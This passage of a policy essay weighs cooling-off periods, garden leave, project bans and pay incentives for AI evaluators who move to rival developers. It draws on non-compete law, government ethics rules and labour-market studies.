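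State laws on non-competes differ widely. Massachusetts limits most non-competes to 12 months and requires the employer to pay at least half the person's salary or give other agreed compensation. Since July 2025, Florida has allowed them to last up to four years for some high earners. British courts enforce non-competes that are no wider than necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using them in Britain to keep some departing AI researchers away from competitors for up to a year, on full pay.

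A law can impose a waiting period before an inspector's next job even where a private contract cannot. If Congress included the waiting period in a tools-only law, it would override California's ban on non-competes. California could also write its own exception to the ban. The Northern District of California already imposes patent litigation bars despite the state's ban, because they are court orders, not private contracts.

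### What today's evaluators have agreed to

No agreement between an AI developer and a private evaluator is publicly known to contain a cooling-off period, though most of these contracts are private and some could include one. Anthropic's published conditions for independence cover money and operational ties, and the OpenAI terms that Mowshowitz quotes cover access, publication and redaction. METR's (2026) account of how it protects secrets includes no rule about its staff's next job.

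The proposals for voluntary standards also lack restrictions on later jobs. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter includes none among its five minimum conditions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) draws on established auditing practice in other high-stakes industries, which would be a natural place to find such a rule. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners but has announced nothing like the examiners' one-year ban.

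Government evaluators face restrictions on their next job because they are officials. The Business Appointment Rules cover staff of the UK AI Security Institute, and section 207 covers staff of the US center. EU officials must report any job they take within two years of leaving. Their institution can forbid the job if it relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's interests. An embedded evaluator from a nonprofit, who may see much more of a training recipe, usually has no equivalent duty.

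### Paid leave

On paid garden leave, which banks often use for departing traders, Tully would stay on her employer's payroll but lose access to files and do no work for anyone else. California lets an employer stop current staff from working for a competitor, but Tully could normally resign at any time, ending both the pay and the restriction. Garden leave based only on a contract would therefore work only if she preferred the pay to the rival's offer.

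A year's leave looks expensive compared with a single inspection. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of work in total, so a year's leave for one employee would cost almost twice as much as the labour for the whole assessment. METR also lists a test of OpenAI's monitoring that took two people, one of them from the nonprofit Redwood Research, three weeks. A year off after three weeks of work would be hard to justify unless the inspectors had seen something as sensitive as reward code.

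Paid leave looks affordable next to current evaluation budgets. Ten people on leave at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The plans in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) come to at least $400 million a year between the two companies. A hundred people on leave would cost $40 million, a tenth of that. A small evaluator without such backers would need the common fund or levy to pay.

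Paid leave also gives inspectors a reason to quit. An inspector who wanted a long holiday could claim to be joining a developer, collect a year's pay and then change her mind. The regulator should ask for a written offer before paying for leave, and let her come back to a job that involves no secrets if the offer falls through.

### Project bans and duties on the hiring company

A project ban would cost less because Tully could start at the rival in September and earn her new salary. She might test models for medical errors and stay off reward design until the following spring. The rival could block her access to the relevant code and keep records of the meetings she attends. But if her new team eats lunch with the agent team, she could explain in a minute the idea of giving credit for partial progress. A project ban seems suitable for someone who saw only a small part of the training recipe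 but too weak for someone who read all the reward code.

A rival that hires an inspector should share the responsibility for any restriction on her work, because it could otherwise ignore the restriction, as Goldman Sachs did with Rohit Bansal's. A tools-only law could require a developer to notify the regulator before hiring a recent inspector, keep her off the forbidden work and certify every few months that it has done so. Every developer would already be subject to the law, so the regulator could fine one that ignored the restriction far more than Tully could pay.

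Developers should not agree privately among themselves to restrict inspectors' next jobs. In 2010 Apple, Google and four other technology companies settled a US government case over agreements not to approach one another's staff. A pact among AI developers not to hire inspectors would risk a similar case. A duty imposed by law would not depend on any agreement between developers.

### Making inspectors want to stay

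A regulator could also reduce departures by offering higher pay, senior technical posts that don't involve management, and time for publishable research between inspections. Raising the pay of 12 inspectors by $100,000 each would cost $1.2 million a year, as much as three years of paid leave at $400,000 each. On cost alone, the raise is worthwhile only if it prevents more than three of the 12 inspectors from leaving each year, which is unlikely.

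But unlike paid leave, a pay rise would attract better candidates and keep experienced inspectors, who are more likely to find a second set of training tasks. It might also discourage leaks by current inspectors, like those by Jeffrey Wada, the audit inspector who resented missing a promotion.

### Whether cooling-off periods work, and whom they put off

There is little direct evidence that cooling-off periods prevent leaks, and an ordinary one would not have stopped David Blaszczak. Compliance is also hard to check. In 2008 GAO estimated that at least 422 former US defence officials could have been working on contracts related to their old agencies, and at least nine on the same contracts they had once overseen. GAO did not find that they had broken the law, but the government had no easy way to know what they were doing.

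The benefit of the auditors' rule is also uncertain. Marshall Geiger, David North and Brendan O'Connell (2005) studied companies that hired finance executives from their own auditors before the Sarbanes-Oxley rule existed. They found no sign that these companies manipulated earnings more than others did. The study examined the quality of accounts after the move, so it provides little evidence about inspectors who carry secrets to a competitor.

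Legal restrictions reduce job moves among technical specialists. Michigan began enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident when it repealed an older law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) found that inventors there then changed employers less often than those in comparable states. The effect was strongest for inventors in narrow technical fields, which would include designing rewards for AI agents. Fewer moves should mean fewer chances to pass on a secret, though the study did not measure leaks.

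People also give up money to avoid restrictions, like the US regulators who kept their salaries just below the threshold. If a tools-only regulator had a similar threshold, its best inspectors might refuse promotion. It would be better to apply the wait to everyone who reads a recipe, whatever their salary.

An unpaid wait could put off many recruits. Suppose a researcher plans to inspect for three years and then join a developer for $600,000 a year. An unpaid year between the two jobs would cost her $600,000, or $200,000 per year of inspecting, which is about the highest ordinary federal salary. If she received $400,000 in paid leave, the cost would fall to about $67,000 per year of inspecting. Some people would still refuse, and qualified inspectors are so scarce that losing even a few would matter. The regulator could ask candidates who turn the job down whether the wait was the reason,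 and shorten it if too many say yes.
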